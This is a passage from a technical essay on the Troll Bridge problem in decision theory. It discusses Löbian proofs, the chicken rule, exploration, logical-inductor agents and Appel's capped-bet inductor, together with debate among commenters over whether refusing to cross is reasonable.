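Demski regards this as a worse failure than that of the proof-based agent, whose decision he accepts. He thinks the probabilistic agent, which can weigh risks, should be unsure whether it would cross for a good reason but should also see that the odds are decent. In the comments, he calls its reasoning circular because it had no prior reason to think that crossing was dumb and could have crossed as a calculated risk.

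### Agents that have not worked everything out

No real agent has probabilities that respect every proof. One commenter argued that an agent that handled logical uncertainty sensibly would cross. It would be confident of its own consistency without being certain, so it would expect to gain by crossing. The troll does not punish agents that cross for this reason. Surviving the crossing would also give the agent independent evidence that it was consistent.

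Demski replied that even an uncertain agent gives B probability 1 once it finds a proof of B, so its earlier uncertainty no longer helps. The commenter's agent may start out 99% confident of a safe crossing, but it will not stay that confident if it updates on what it proves.

This reply assumes that a proof of B exists, which another commenter doubted. Step 4 goes from "PA proves B" to "the agent expects −10 from crossing". That inference is safe for an omniscient agent, but a limited agent may not have found the proof, and might then cross for ordinary reasons. Step 4 would hold if □B meant that the agent's own search finds a proof of B. But a search that ends after finitely many steps proves only finitely many sentences, while Löb's theorem applies to systems that contain all of PA. The commenter found it strange that a troll could defeat an omniscient agent but not a more limited one,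 and admitted having no proof that the limited agent was safe.

Demski agreed that □B must mean that the agent's search finds a proof. But he said Löb's theorem can still be used, because a theorem prover with limited resources can prove a version of it about itself. He believed the details were in Andrew Critch's work on a bounded Löb's theorem. The 5-and-10 problem has the same ambiguity, which a long enough search removes.

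He also conceded that the limited case is more complicated. A bounded search may not find the right Löbian proof, so the argument needs further assumptions about how the agent searches, which he did not spell out for the bridge. The objection therefore shows that the proof for an omniscient agent does not automatically apply to a limited one, which may well cross if it stops searching early. But this is little help to anyone who wants agents to do better by thinking longer, because a longer search makes the agent more likely to find the proof and refuse to cross.

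### From the chicken rule to forced exploration

The agent never crosses, so it never sees the result. An obvious remedy is to make it cross occasionally at random so that it can learn. This would work against a troll that reacts only if PA is inconsistent. A random crossing would not indicate that PA is inconsistent, so the proof of B would fail, and the agent would see the bridge hold.

But the troll is supposed to punish crossing for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea, and a random crossing has no such reason behind it. Demski also argues that forced exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule. He gets from one to the other in small steps:

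1. The agent takes an action if PA proves that it will not take it. This is the original chicken rule.
2. The agent takes an action if it gives that action probability 0. This comes to the same thing for an agent that gives probability 0 to what PA refutes and to nothing else.
3. The agent takes an action if its probability falls below some small number ε. An agent has little experience of actions it hardly ever takes, so its conditional expectations about them are likely to be poor, and the rule treats them as if they were undefined.
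4. The agent takes an action at random with probability ε. An outside source now supplies the randomness, whereas under the previous rule the agent's own probabilities determine when it does something unexpected.

In *Musings on Exploration*, Alex Appel explains why estimates conditional on an action get less accurate as that action becomes less likely. The agent finds the probability of a safe crossing, given that it crosses, by dividing P(cross and safe) by P(cross). If its estimate of P(cross and safe) is off by 0.001, the result is off by 0.002 when P(cross) is 0.5, but by 0.5 when P(cross) is 0.002.

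The chicken rule and forced exploration also have similar purposes. The chicken rule keeps every action logically possible from the agent's point of view, so the agent can reason sensibly about each one. Forced exploration makes the agent try every action, so it can estimate the results from data.

If PA is consistent, the original chicken rule never fires and only affects what the agent can prove, but forced exploration really happens, and so do the explosions. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* also warns that the analogy between the two may not hold once exploration is better understood, since Löb's theorem may not carry over to a probabilistic setting. The proofs about exploring agents therefore need to be checked separately.

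### The bridge as a repeated problem

Demski's exploring agent comes to the bridge repeatedly. Each time, it explores with a small probability, flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. When it is not exploring, it takes any action to which it gives probability 0. If there is no such action, it takes the action with the higher expected utility, breaking ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. Demski again assumes that the agent's probabilities respect logic.

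For any given round, let B be the statement that crossing in that round gives −10. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses. PA also proves that staying off gives 0, so if PA is consistent, staying off has the higher expected utility and the agent can only have crossed by exploring. If PA is inconsistent, the agent crosses because P(cross) is 0. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases. We can formalize this reasoning in PA, so PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

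Experience now supports the agent's belief. If PA is consistent, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. The troll would leave the bridge standing if the agent crossed because crossing looked better, but the agent never does so and never observes that outcome. Exploration is meant to correct beliefs about untried actions, but here it provides data only about the crossings that the troll punishes.

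All these versions depend on some form of the chicken rule, so one could respond by dropping the rule. Demski thinks this would be a severe conclusion, because spurious proofs are much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. Anyone who drops the rule needs another way to block spurious proofs, perhaps a full account of logical counterfactuals. He also says that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

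### Does a logical inductor eventually stop crossing?

The exploring agent above treats proofs as ordinary observations when it updates its probabilities. Demski admits this is not a particularly good way to handle logical uncertainty. Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) is a more serious candidate because a logical inductor is designed to have reasonable beliefs before it has proofs.

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski claims that an LIDT agent with forced exploration also fails, and more frustratingly. It may cross successfully for a long time, reliably getting +10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, but then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. Demski omits the proof of this claim, saying only that it is more complicated than the others.

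He had earlier sketched an argument for a related agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), where he credits the ideas mainly to Eisenstat. In round n, this agent runs a logical inductor for a short time f(n) and uses its prices to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the prices of an inductor that has run for longer, up to n, and returns an action. The agent also explores occasionally. Staying off the bridge gives 5, crossing gives 10, and crossing while exploring gives 0. Let Bₙ be the sentence "if the agent crosses in round n, it gets 0". In outline, the argument is:

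1. Suppose that a proof of Bₙ appears by time f(n), and that the agent crosses in round n.
2. The agent was either exploring or following a policy that the early inductor judged best.
3. If n is large enough, the early inductor's prices take the proof into account. It expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying off, so it does not choose a policy that crosses.
4. So the agent was exploring, and it got 0.
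5. For large enough n, then, a proof of Bₙ by time f(n) would make Bₙ true. By an application of Löb's theorem, the agent concludes that Bₙ holds for every large enough n.
6. The early inductor can tell whether n is large enough by checking whether its prices are close enough to consistent for step 3. From then on the agent stays off the bridge except when it explores.

Demski says that making f grow very slowly, so that the early inductor chooses a policy before it has seen the proof, only postpones the agent's failure. As long as f keeps growing, the early inductor eventually sees the proof.

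The argument depends on the words "large enough". Whenever the agent chooses to cross and gets 10, Bₙ is false for that round, so a sound proof cannot cover it. Such a proof can cover only rounds in which a proof of Bₙ would certainly keep the agent off the bridge. A long run of safe crossings is therefore no evidence against Bₙ in some later round. But if the agent never reaches a point at which a proof of Bₙ would reliably change its choice, step 3 never holds and the argument does not apply.

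Demski says he had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, did not believe the sketch, though he said he had not thought about it very carefully either. He wanted more care with "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem. As a test case, he asked what happens if a trader who starts with 90% of the money in the market really wants the agent to cross and tries to make it do so.

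A rich trader can steer an LIDT agent in other problems. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes one that spends all its wealth on bets about what would follow from each action. Its bets about the action the agent takes are accurate, and its wild bets about the other action are never settled, so it loses nothing and can repeat this in the next round. Christiano's trader would use its wealth to make the agent cross the bridge. Its bets are settled, and they pay off unless the agent was exploring. The longer the agent keeps crossing, the more money this trader should make.

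Demski answered that it depends on how a proof affects prices. In one version of logical induction, the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as the deductive process proves it. If the process proves that crossing is bad, a trader who has bet heavily on crossing immediately loses all its money. In the standard version, the price can lag behind the proof. Demski said he would be surprised if this lag changed the result much, but he could see how it might block the proof, and he agreed that the argument needed a more thorough check.

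In *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), Appel found that an agent probably ends up refusing to cross if its inductor raises a sentence's price to $1 as soon as the sentence is proved. An agent with a standard inductor also appears able to end up refusing, because traders can bet without limit on a sentence once PA has proved it, and so outbid even a very rich opponent. Appel also designed a modified inductor that limits such bets, and an agent using it seems able to keep crossing. He thinks the same loophole affects the 5-and-10 problem, and strongly suspects that arranging the order in which proofs appear could make an agent with any given inductor settle on either bill.

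These findings make Demski's story plausible, in which a single proof overrides a long record of safe crossings, but they don't establish that every standard LIDT agent must eventually stop crossing. Appel claims only that such agents appear able to fail, and hedges even the result about prices that jump to $1. Demski repeated the stronger claim in 2019, after Appel's post, but didn't prove it.

### Why a plain reinforcement learner is a different case

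A reinforcement learner finds out which actions work best by trying them and tracking the rewards. A typical one does no logical reasoning, so it doesn't need the chicken rule and will never find a Löbian proof. But it still has to explore, and a troll can punish it for exploring.

Suppose such an agent explores in 2% of rounds and crosses in half of those, and the bridge blows up only on these exploratory crossings. If the agent starts out expecting a bad result, it crosses in 1% of rounds, gets −10 each time, and never stops expecting a bad result. If it starts out expecting a good result, it also crosses by choice in the other 98% of rounds. Out of every 100 rounds, it gets +10 in 98 and −10 in 1, so a crossing yields about 9.8 on average and the agent keeps crossing.

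In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel says he thinks it is unfair to judge agents by how they handle a troll of this kind. Exploration lets an agent learn what its actions cause, much as a randomised controlled trial does in medicine. He argues that we should not demand optimal performance in an environment that undermines this ability, especially since one can design similar trolls for most other methods of exploring. He suspects that people would do no better against a troll that blew up the bridge whenever they crossed just to see what would happen.

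Demski agrees that the problem is unfair to a reinforcement learner, but he does not think it is the real Troll Bridge. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) gives two tests for telling the difference. One is whether the agent fails regardless of its initial beliefs. The probabilistic argument troubles Demski because the agent refuses to cross however confident it is that PA is consistent. It would not be odd for an agent to refuse only when it thought PA was quite likely to be inconsistent. The reinforcement learner does not fail regardless of its initial beliefs, because it gets across if it starts out optimistic enough.

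Optimism doesn't help if the troll is changed to also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses without a record of successful crossings to justify the choice. The first crossing can never have such a record, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent can never build a record. Every reinforcement learner then fails, whatever it expected at the start.

This example fails Demski's other test, which is whether we still feel that the agent could simply have crossed. With the modified troll, there is nothing the learner could have done. Its reaction is sensible, and Demski compares it to someone who stops putting a hand in the fire after getting burned every time.

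The omniscient probabilistic agent meets both conditions. It refuses to cross no matter what probability it assigns to PA's consistency, and only its own argument that crossing would be unsafe keeps it from crossing safely. It is still unclear whether failure in LIDT agents depends on their starting beliefs, as it does for the reinforcement learner. It would if some standard inductors keep crossing because rich traders favour it while others stop.

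## The view that refusing to cross is reasonable

Demski argues that the agent should not be certain of an explosion, but several commenters on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was right to expect one.

### The case for refusing

A commenter who posts as Gurkenglas restated the proof in ordinary English. An agent that crosses only on proof can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I cross.
2. Then I must have proved that crossing is a good idea.
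3. Crossing is a good idea only if my logic is consistent, so I have proved that my logic is consistent.
4. Only an inconsistent logic proves its own consistency, so my logic is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I had better stay off.

The reasoning seemed sane to Gurkenglas when put this way. Step 4, which nobody in the discussion disputes, is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and Eisenstat's original argument used the same approach. The step still involves self-reference, because Gödel's theorem is Löb's theorem applied to ⊥. But the argument looks less circular than the Löbian version because it doesn't assume that the agent has a proof that crossing is bad.

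Another commenter pointed out that we would draw the same conclusion as the agent, since anyone who has its code can see that if an agent with this code crosses, PA is inconsistent. The agent is therefore reasoning correctly about the kind of agent it is. The commenter found the outcome disappointing but doubted that the agent had made a mistake. An agent designed to act only when certain that its logic was consistent would never act, because it could never be certain of that, and it would not be doing anything wrong either.

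Another defence compares supposing an action to adding an axiom. If a theory can neither prove nor refute a statement, supposing the statement should give the same result as adding it to the theory, as when the axiom of choice is added to the set theory ZF to give ZFC. If PA proves only truths, it can neither prove nor refute "the agent crosses". Adding that statement as an axiom rules out every case in which PA is consistent, which leaves the agent nothing to be uncertain about.

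Demski replied that he did not totally disagree, but he was much more inclined to say that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that we can't demand so much of counterfactuals, than to call this counterfactual perfectly reasonable. The defence shows that the agent's certainty follows from supposing that it crosses. The dispute is over whether an agent should evaluate an option by treating it as a new axiom.

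### Whether the agent controls PA's consistency

Demski also objects that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. Gurkenglas did not see this in the agent's reasoning, and compared the agent to someone who jumps off a roof if and only if he can (falsely) prove that jumping is wise. Gurkenglas asked if that person, in choosing whether to jump, also chooses whether he is insane.

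Demski answered that he was not attributing any belief about causes to the agent. The agent chooses by checking what each action implies. Since crossing implies that PA is inconsistent, the agent behaves as if it controlled PA's consistency. Supporters of causal decision theory (CDT) similarly criticise evidential decision theory (EDT) for treating correlation as causation, and EDT's supporters also reject that description.

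Demski reports discussions in which some defenders of proof-based decision theory argued that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think its action can control PA's consistency. A proof-based agent has no notion of control beyond what provably follows from its actions, so it controls whether PA is consistent in the same sense that it controls how much money it gets in the 5-and-10 problem. These defenders conclude that the agent's reasoning is not bad and that the problem is unfair. Demski thinks that whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to believe it has this control.

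One commenter wrote a speech in which the agent defends itself, but wasn't sure whether to believe it. The agent says it can control the consistency of PA because everything can. If someone who reasons in PA saw a rolling ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent. The only reason to think nobody could see this is that it would be a contradiction, and a reasoner who uses PA cannot rule out contradictions. A clear line between perceiving and thinking might have kept the ball separate from the logic, but the agent's design has no such line. So if the agent does something its code implies it won't do, it makes PA inconsistent. The agent concludes that anyone who wants it to behave differently should give it a new theory of logic.

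Demski rejected the comparison with the ball. For any statement A, PA proves that A and not-A are not both true, so the agent can be certain that the ball will not both stop and roll on, even if it is not certain that PA is consistent. The troll's condition is instead about whether a certain proof exists, which PA does not settle. In Demski's words, the agent believes that the world is consistent and is "just not so sure about PA". The commenter replied that if PA is inconsistent, an agent with no wider system to think in believes every statement and its negation, so the distinction makes no difference to it. That is true, but the dispute is about an agent whose logic is consistent, and the comparison fails for that agent.

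The rest of the speech is easier to defend. Demski does not find it absurd in itself that an agent could control PA's consistency by doing something other than what PA proves it will do. His two objections are indirect. First, it seems absurd to be sure the bridge will collapse, particularly when the reason for thinking so is, in some sense, just that one thinks so. Second, agents who reason like this get poor results. The second objection has little force against the proof-based agent, because Demski accepts its decision, so his case against that agent rests on the first objection, that the reasoning is circular.

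### The queen sacrifice

Demski used a chess example to explain the circularity. To find out whether a move is insane, a player has to work out its consequences without assuming that whoever makes it is insane. Otherwise the player may avoid a move just because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player thinks only poor players put their queens in danger, and a poor player would bungle a four-move checkmate. The player therefore expects to bungle it after moving the queen, and leaves the queen where it is. This is the mistake Demski had in mind.

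Gurkenglas did not think refusing was always a mistake. A player who has some evidence that a queen sacrifice will work, but no proof, may be right to trust the rule of thumb that queen sacrifices usually fail. Gurkenglas asked for a chess-like game in which an agent that requires proof could prove that queen sacrifices fail, and would therefore score worse than some other agent. Demski could offer only a version of Troll Bridge with the opponent as the troll. The opponent knows the player's source code and defeats a certain strategy only if the player adopts it for a dumb reason. Demski guessed correctly that this was not what Gurkenglas wanted.

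Gurkenglas then argued that players should draw conclusions about their own skill from their own moves. If someone's skill varies from day to day and their last few moves were dumb, they shouldn't rely on their skill today, and they can work this out in advance. To make the point precise, Gurkenglas imagined a program whose moves three subroutines choose by vote, with unknown weights:

- Johnny likes good chess. He thinks that moves A and B, which both begin a gambit, would win 80% of the time if he played alone, and that move C would win 75% of the time. He votes for A and B.
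- Timmy likes moving big pieces, and would ruin the gambit. He gives C his full vote, B a fifth of it, and A nothing.
- Spike tries to win, taking the other two into account.

Johnny likes A and B equally, and Spike can vote for A and against B. If B wins anyway, Timmy probably has a lot of weight, and the gambit will probably fail. So Spike has good reason to treat A and B differently, even though they would be equally good if Johnny controlled the program. To reason this way, Spike has to treat the program's choice of move as evidence about how well it will play later, which is the kind of inference Demski warned against.

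Demski conceded that it makes perfect sense to expect more dumb moves after one that looks dumb. He also conceded that if the agent at the bridge is doing something similar, its reasoning makes sense too.

Demski still held a narrower claim, that it makes no sense to expect dumb moves to follow if that expectation is the only reason the first move looks dumb. The player in his example had a separate reason for suspicion, the rule of thumb about queens. Without that rule, the player would think the move bad because bad play would follow, and expect bad play because the move was bad. Demski admitted that he had no natural example of anyone reasoning this way.

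The chess example therefore helps the defenders of refusal more than it helps Demski. He has defended EDT at length against criticisms of this kind, and he acknowledges that his defences work for the chess example but not for Troll Bridge.

### The comparison with Smoking Lesion

Smoking Lesion matches Troll Bridge at five points:

| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault in the agent | A lesion | An inconsistent logic |
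| Action that the fault encourages | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the fault does | It makes cancer more likely | It makes the troll blow up the bridge |
| Reason the agent holds back | Smoking is correlated with cancer | A Löbian proof links crossing to disaster |
| What seems wrong | The agent should smoke | The agent should not expect an explosion |

The match is imperfect in the last row, because the EDT agent in Smoking Lesion seems to do the wrong thing, whereas the proof-based agent seems only to believe the wrong thing. Demski therefore says that the analogy alone shouldn't convince anyone, and that one has to see real EDT fail on Troll Bridge. The probabilistic version provides that example, because the agent's decision looks wrong there as well.

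Demski does not explain in the post why he is dissatisfied with Smoking Lesion, but the story has a well-known weakness. It doesn't specify how the lesion would make an EDT agent smoke. If the lesion works by causing a craving, the agent can notice the craving before deciding. Smoking then gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking after all. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence.

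This reply does not work in Troll Bridge. The agent's code specifies exactly how an inconsistent logic would make it cross, but the agent has no equivalent of the craving to consult, since PA, if consistent, cannot settle beforehand whether it is consistent. The evidence in Smoking Lesion also comes from other people, who may not choose as the agent does, while the proof in Troll Bridge is about the agent's own code. This makes Troll Bridge a harder test for EDT, but it also helps those who defend refusal, because a theorem about the agent itself is harder to dismiss than a statistical correlation among other people.

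Demski did not soften his criticism of refusing to cross. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he calls the problem "real and concerning" and says that EDT agents are "doing silly things" at the bridge. The post otherwise argues for EDT's way of evaluating actions, so his objection does not come from a prior preference for CDT.

### Right for an onlooker, wrong for the agent

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* took a middle position. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent should not use that inference to decide what to do. It should consider only what its action would cause, not whatever else the action implies. The commenter also thought that PA's consistency controls what the agent does, not the other way around. Demski agreed with all of this and said it was the problem he had been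 pointing at.

It is hard to say which implications the agent should screen out. In reply to this proposal, someone imagined a bridge that is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. This reasoning also runs backwards from the action to its cause, yet it seems sane. The answer was that the agent doesn't need the backward step. If a proof of safety would make the bridge safe, Löb's theorem shows that the bridge is safe, whatever the agent does.

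The next suggestion was a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent would decide to cross. The reply was that this description is not enough to justify crossing, because it also holds if the bridge is unsafe and the agent will not cross. Both sides of the "if and only if" are then false, which makes the statement true, and staying off is still correct.

That reply works when the two statements merely happen to agree. It does not deal with cases where something reliably ties the world to the agent's decision, such as the predictor in Newcomb's problem or an identical copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that considers only what its action causes will take both boxes and defect against its copy, and many people in this literature consider both choices mistakes.

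Gurkenglas suggested extending logic with an ordering that records which statements cause which others. An agent could then accept only proofs in which its action causes the payoff, and we could say that it stays off the bridge because it is sane. Nobody in the thread worked out how to define the ordering. Without a definition, the middle position identifies the step that seems wrong but doesn't provide a decision procedure.

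### Who decides what counts as a bad reason

The troll punishes crossing for a bad reason, so the fairness of the problem depends on what that means. One commenter could not find a definition under which EDT agents have to fail and other agents do not. A reason might count as bad, for example, if the agent expects a good result from crossing although PA proves that the result is −10, or if it crosses because of the chicken rule. Take an agent that estimates the results of crossing and of staying off by any method whatever, and crosses if crossing looks better. Assume only that it expects more than −10 from staying off. Then:

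1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Either the chicken rule made it cross, or it expected more than −10 from crossing.
3. Both count as bad reasons under this definition, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. A proof that crossing gives −10 would therefore make it true that crossing gives −10, and by Löb's theorem it is true.

Any such agent gets blown up if it crosses, however it estimates the results of its actions. It could avoid this only by expecting a payoff of −10 or worse from not crossing, which would be silly.

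Demski had not considered this definition, or had forgotten it, and he rejected it because it begs the question. Troll Bridge is meant to test whether an agent should evaluate actions by what provably follows from them. Defining the troll to punish every departure from provable consequences assumes that the agent should. Someone who thinks that a proof about an action need not settle what would happen if the agent took it will not agree that ignoring the proof means crossing for a bad reason. Demski says the only surprise is that this troll also punishes agents that do follow proofs, such as EDT agents.

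The original problem is troubling because the agent seems to mishandle its situation despite having a completely correct description of it. If the troll would blow up the bridge under any agent that crossed, refusing to cross would be the right choice, and the example would no longer be troubling.

Demski's own rule for redesigning the troll is that supporters of the theory being tested must agree that the reason looks bad. An inconsistent PA meets this condition for proof-based decision theory. A proof-based agent would regard the inconsistency as bad news in most situations, because the agent could not then expect to make good decisions.

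This rule makes the test depend on what a theory's supporters will admit, and Demski grants that the question is open even for his own examples. It is least clear for the chicken rule, the only thing the troll punishes in the probabilistic version. A supporter of EDT could say that the chicken rule is just a safeguard for cases where conditional expectations are undefined, not a reason for crossing. Appel similarly complains that punishing exploration is unfair.

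### How the verdict differs between the two agents

After the chess exchange, the question was whether the agent has any non-circular reason to think crossing is dumb. Demski could see one for the proof-based agent. It cannot know that crossing is safe, and it never takes a risk without proof, so it would cross only if its reasoning had gone wrong. He was not sure this settles the matter, because the proof may still depend on the circular inference. But he could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent is more like the sensible chess player than the crazy one.

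This defense does not apply to the probabilistic agent, because it can take risks. The commenter Andrew Sauer expected an uncertain agent to cross. The commenter who compared actions to axioms thought the original agent was unreasonable only in being too cautious, and that a logical inductor might cross if it wanted to enough. But caution does not explain the probabilistic agent's refusal, because it refuses no matter how small the loss from an explosion would be. Demski calls its reasoning "completely wrong".

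A correct belief about crossing does not justify the probabilistic agent's design. A defender can still say that the belief is correct, since PA proves that this agent gets −10 if it crosses, and an onlooker with the code can check the proof. But the proof-based agent gives up the 10 points because its designers required it to have a proof before acting. The probabilistic agent's designers set no such requirement, and it gives up the points because it accepts the Löbian proof as a sufficient reason not to cross. That proof works only because the agent would accept it.

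## The view that proofs should have less power over the decision

The Löbian proof works only if finding it would keep the agent from crossing. If the agent would cross anyway, "PA proves that crossing ends badly" does not imply that crossing ends badly, so Löb's theorem does not apply. A designer could try to arrange this by limiting how much a proof can change the agent's beliefs, or by having the agent decide before it finds the proof.

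### How a proof outbids every other trader

In a logical inductor, a proof affects prices through the traders who bet on it. Appel found that the standard algorithm puts almost no limit on those bets, and he describes the loophole in *Passing Troll Bridge*.

The algorithm gives each trader a budget, which is the most it may lose. To enforce the budget, it checks every assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems published so far. If a new order could take the trader past its budget under any of these assignments, the algorithm shrinks the order. This works well for a sentence that has not yet been proved or disproved. But once the deductive process has published a proof of φ, every remaining assignment makes φ true, so a trader that buys φ for less than $1 cannot lose. The algorithm then does not shrink the order, however large it is and however little money the trader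 has. The only limit is the largest number the trader has time to write down, which Appel says grows double-exponentially with the day.

His example is the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose a rich trader keeps the agent away from the $10 bill by betting heavily that taking it leads to being mauled by wolves. Then a proof appears that taking the $10 yields $10 and no wolves. A small trader that has been waiting for such a proof names the biggest number it can and buys that many shares in the proved sentence. This purchase outweighs the rich trader's bets, so the agent takes the $10.

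The loophole that helps the agent there harms it at the bridge. Suppose a proof appears, before round n, that crossing in round n ends in an explosion. A small trader bets an enormous amount on it, the expected value of crossing collapses, and the agent crosses only if it is exploring. The troll blows up the bridge on exploratory crossings, so the proved sentence is true, which is the premise Löb's theorem requires. Demski had wondered whether the lag between a proof and its effect on prices might block the argument for a standard inductor. The loophole suggests that a trader can eliminate that lag as soon as the proof appears.

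### A cap on the size of a bet

Appel's repair is a different budget rule. Let b be a trader's budget, and let w be the lowest value that its earlier trades could still turn out to have, which is negative if it may have lost money. If the trader asks to trade m shares today, the new rule divides its order by

max(1, m / (b + w))

An order for b + w shares or fewer goes through unchanged, and a larger order shrinks to b + w shares. For example, a trader with a budget of $10 whose earlier trades may have lost $4 can trade at most 6 shares, even if it orders a million. A trader that has lost, or may have lost, its whole budget can't trade at all.

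A share can never lose more than $1, so this rule still keeps traders within their budgets, but it now also applies to proved sentences. A trader with $6 left can buy only 6 shares of a theorem, even though it could not lose money by buying more. Appel calls b + w the trader's score. A trader can raise its score only by making money, so a newcomer with a proof can no longer outbid a much wealthier trader.

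### The enforcing trader

The cap only allows a rich trader to keep its influence after a proof appears. For the agent to cross, someone must also supply a rich trader that favours crossing. Appel adds one by hand and calls it the enforcer.

In his version of the problem, crossing safely is worth 1, staying off is worth 0.5, and crossing while exploring is worth 0. From some day on, the inductor's estimate for staying off is within 0.005 of the true value, and so below 0.505. The agent will therefore cross if its estimate for crossing stays above 0.505, and the enforcer is meant to keep it there.

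The enforcer can hold up the expected value of crossing by buying the claims whose prices determine it. Garrabrant and colleagues define an inductor's expectation on day n of a quantity U between 0 and 1 as the average price of the n claims "U > 0", "U > 1/n", "U > 2/n" and so on up to "U > (n−1)/n". These claims are all true if U is 1 and all false if U is 0. The enforcer can buy them conditional on the agent crossing. If the agent crosses, each bet pays $1 if its claim is true, and the enforcer loses the price it paid if the claim is false. If the agent doesn't cross, the bet is void.

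The enforcer trades as follows:

1. It does nothing until an "awakening day", chosen late enough that the estimate for staying off has settled below 0.505.
2. After that, it buys any of the claims about crossing that costs less than 51 cents.
3. The lower the price falls, the more it buys. It commits everything it has by the time any of these prices reaches 50.5 cents.
4. Unless somebody can sell more shares than the enforcer can buy, all the prices therefore stay above 50.5 cents, the agent expects more than 0.505 from crossing, and it crosses.

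The enforcer raises its bid gradually because the inductor admits only traders whose orders vary continuously with prices.

Appel treats all the other traders as a single opponent, the supertrader. The algorithm looks for prices at which purchases and sales approximately cancel, so the supertrader sells every share the enforcer buys. The supertrader can force the price down only if its score overtakes the enforcer's. The designer chooses the enforcer's starting score, X. Appel proves that the supertrader's score is never more than 7 minus the most that the enforcer's past trades might have earned, so that score starts at 7 or less.

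Suppose a proof appears that crossing in round n gives 0. The supertrader can sell claims about crossing without risk, but only up to its score. The enforcer has a higher score and buys all the claims on offer, so the agent still crosses, and the bridge holds unless the agent is exploring. The proof's conclusion is then false, so no such proof exists if PA proves only truths. A reply under *Passing Troll Bridge* gives a similar account, in which the agent never sees a proof of an explosion because it would disbelieve one.

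### The contest between the two bankrolls

The enforcer also has to stay richer than its opponent, round after round. Here the odds favour it heavily. It pays at most 51 cents for a share, so it gains at least 49 cents on each share when the agent crosses safely, and loses at most 51 cents when the bridge blows up. If the agent explores in 2% of rounds and crosses in half of those, the enforcer's average gain per share is at least

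0.98 × 0.49 − 0.01 × 0.51 ≈ 0.475

The supertrader loses the same amount. It could rely on a run of early explosions, or try to sell a huge number of shares before its losses come in. But an open bet counts against a trader's score at its worst possible value, so the supertrader soon reaches the limit on how many shares it may sell.

Appel relies on several assumptions:

- News about the bridge must not arrive in a way that is biased against crossing. If the deductive process published explosions promptly but held back most reports of safe crossings, the enforcer would record its losses and have to wait for its gains, and could run out of money. An agent that sees its payoff straight after each round avoids the problem.
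- Nobody knows anything about a round's payoff until a report of it arrives. Appel calls this a simplification and doesn't expect it to change much.
- Exploration, which is only pseudorandom, behaves as if it were truly random.
- A gambler who keeps playing a losing game against a sufficiently richer opponent will, with very high probability, never catch up.

The last assumption is a conjecture, though Appel is "extremely confident" of it. It resembles the classical gambler's ruin results, in which a gambler in an unfavourable game eventually goes broke whatever the strategy. It looks safe, because in an unfavourable game without borrowing, the chance that a gambler ever multiplies the starting stake by K is at most 1/K. A player who starts with 7, for example, has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 700. A proof would still need to extend this bound to a market in which many bets are open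 at once.

Given all this, a designer can choose X large enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent crosses in every round after the awakening day except when it explores.

### What the cap costs

The capped market is not a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it. Suppose PA has proved φ, and on each day n the market still prices φ at 1/n² below $1. A trader that buys n² shares on day n makes $1 a day forever, at no risk. A standard inductor cannot leave such a gap open, because it would fill that trader's orders in full. Under the cap, a trader with wealth w can buy about w shares, so its wealth grows on day n by a factor of at most 1 + 1/n². Even if it bet as much as it could every day from the first, it would never quadruple its money. The gap can therefore close too slowly to satisfy the definition of a logical inductor.

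Appel nevertheless claims that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds for the capped market. The proofs describe a trader that would profit if the theorem failed. Nearly all of these traders keep their trades below their lowest possible wealth plus a constant, which the cap allows, and Appel says the rest can be rewritten to move at most one share at a time. In one of the theorems that matters at the bridge, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. An inductor thus learns to trust PA for every practical purpose. If Appel is right, the cap sacrifices very little of what made logical inductors attractive.

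More seriously, the method depends on the designer's choice of X. An agent with no enforcer, or a poor one, might still refuse to cross, so whether an agent crosses depends on its starting beliefs, as it does for a reinforcement learner. By Demski's standard this is still progress over an agent that refuses whatever it believed at the start. The enforcer is also only betting, so if the bridge really did collapse every time, it would lose about 51 cents on every share it bought, run out of money, and stop influencing the agent.

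The cap protects rich traders whether or not they are right. In the 5-and-10 example, the trader that warned of wolves would survive the proof that the $10 bill is safe. Its bets about the $10 are void whenever the agent takes the $5, so it loses money only when the agent explores. The agent might leave the $10 alone for a long time, even though it had an elementary proof that taking it was better. The standard rule corrects this mistake immediately because it lets a proof override every trader, but that same feature causes the trouble at the bridge.

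In *Passing Troll Bridge*, Appel calls the design "horribly hacky" and "custom-designed", and he expects the true solution not to use exploration steps.

### Choosing a policy before the proof appears

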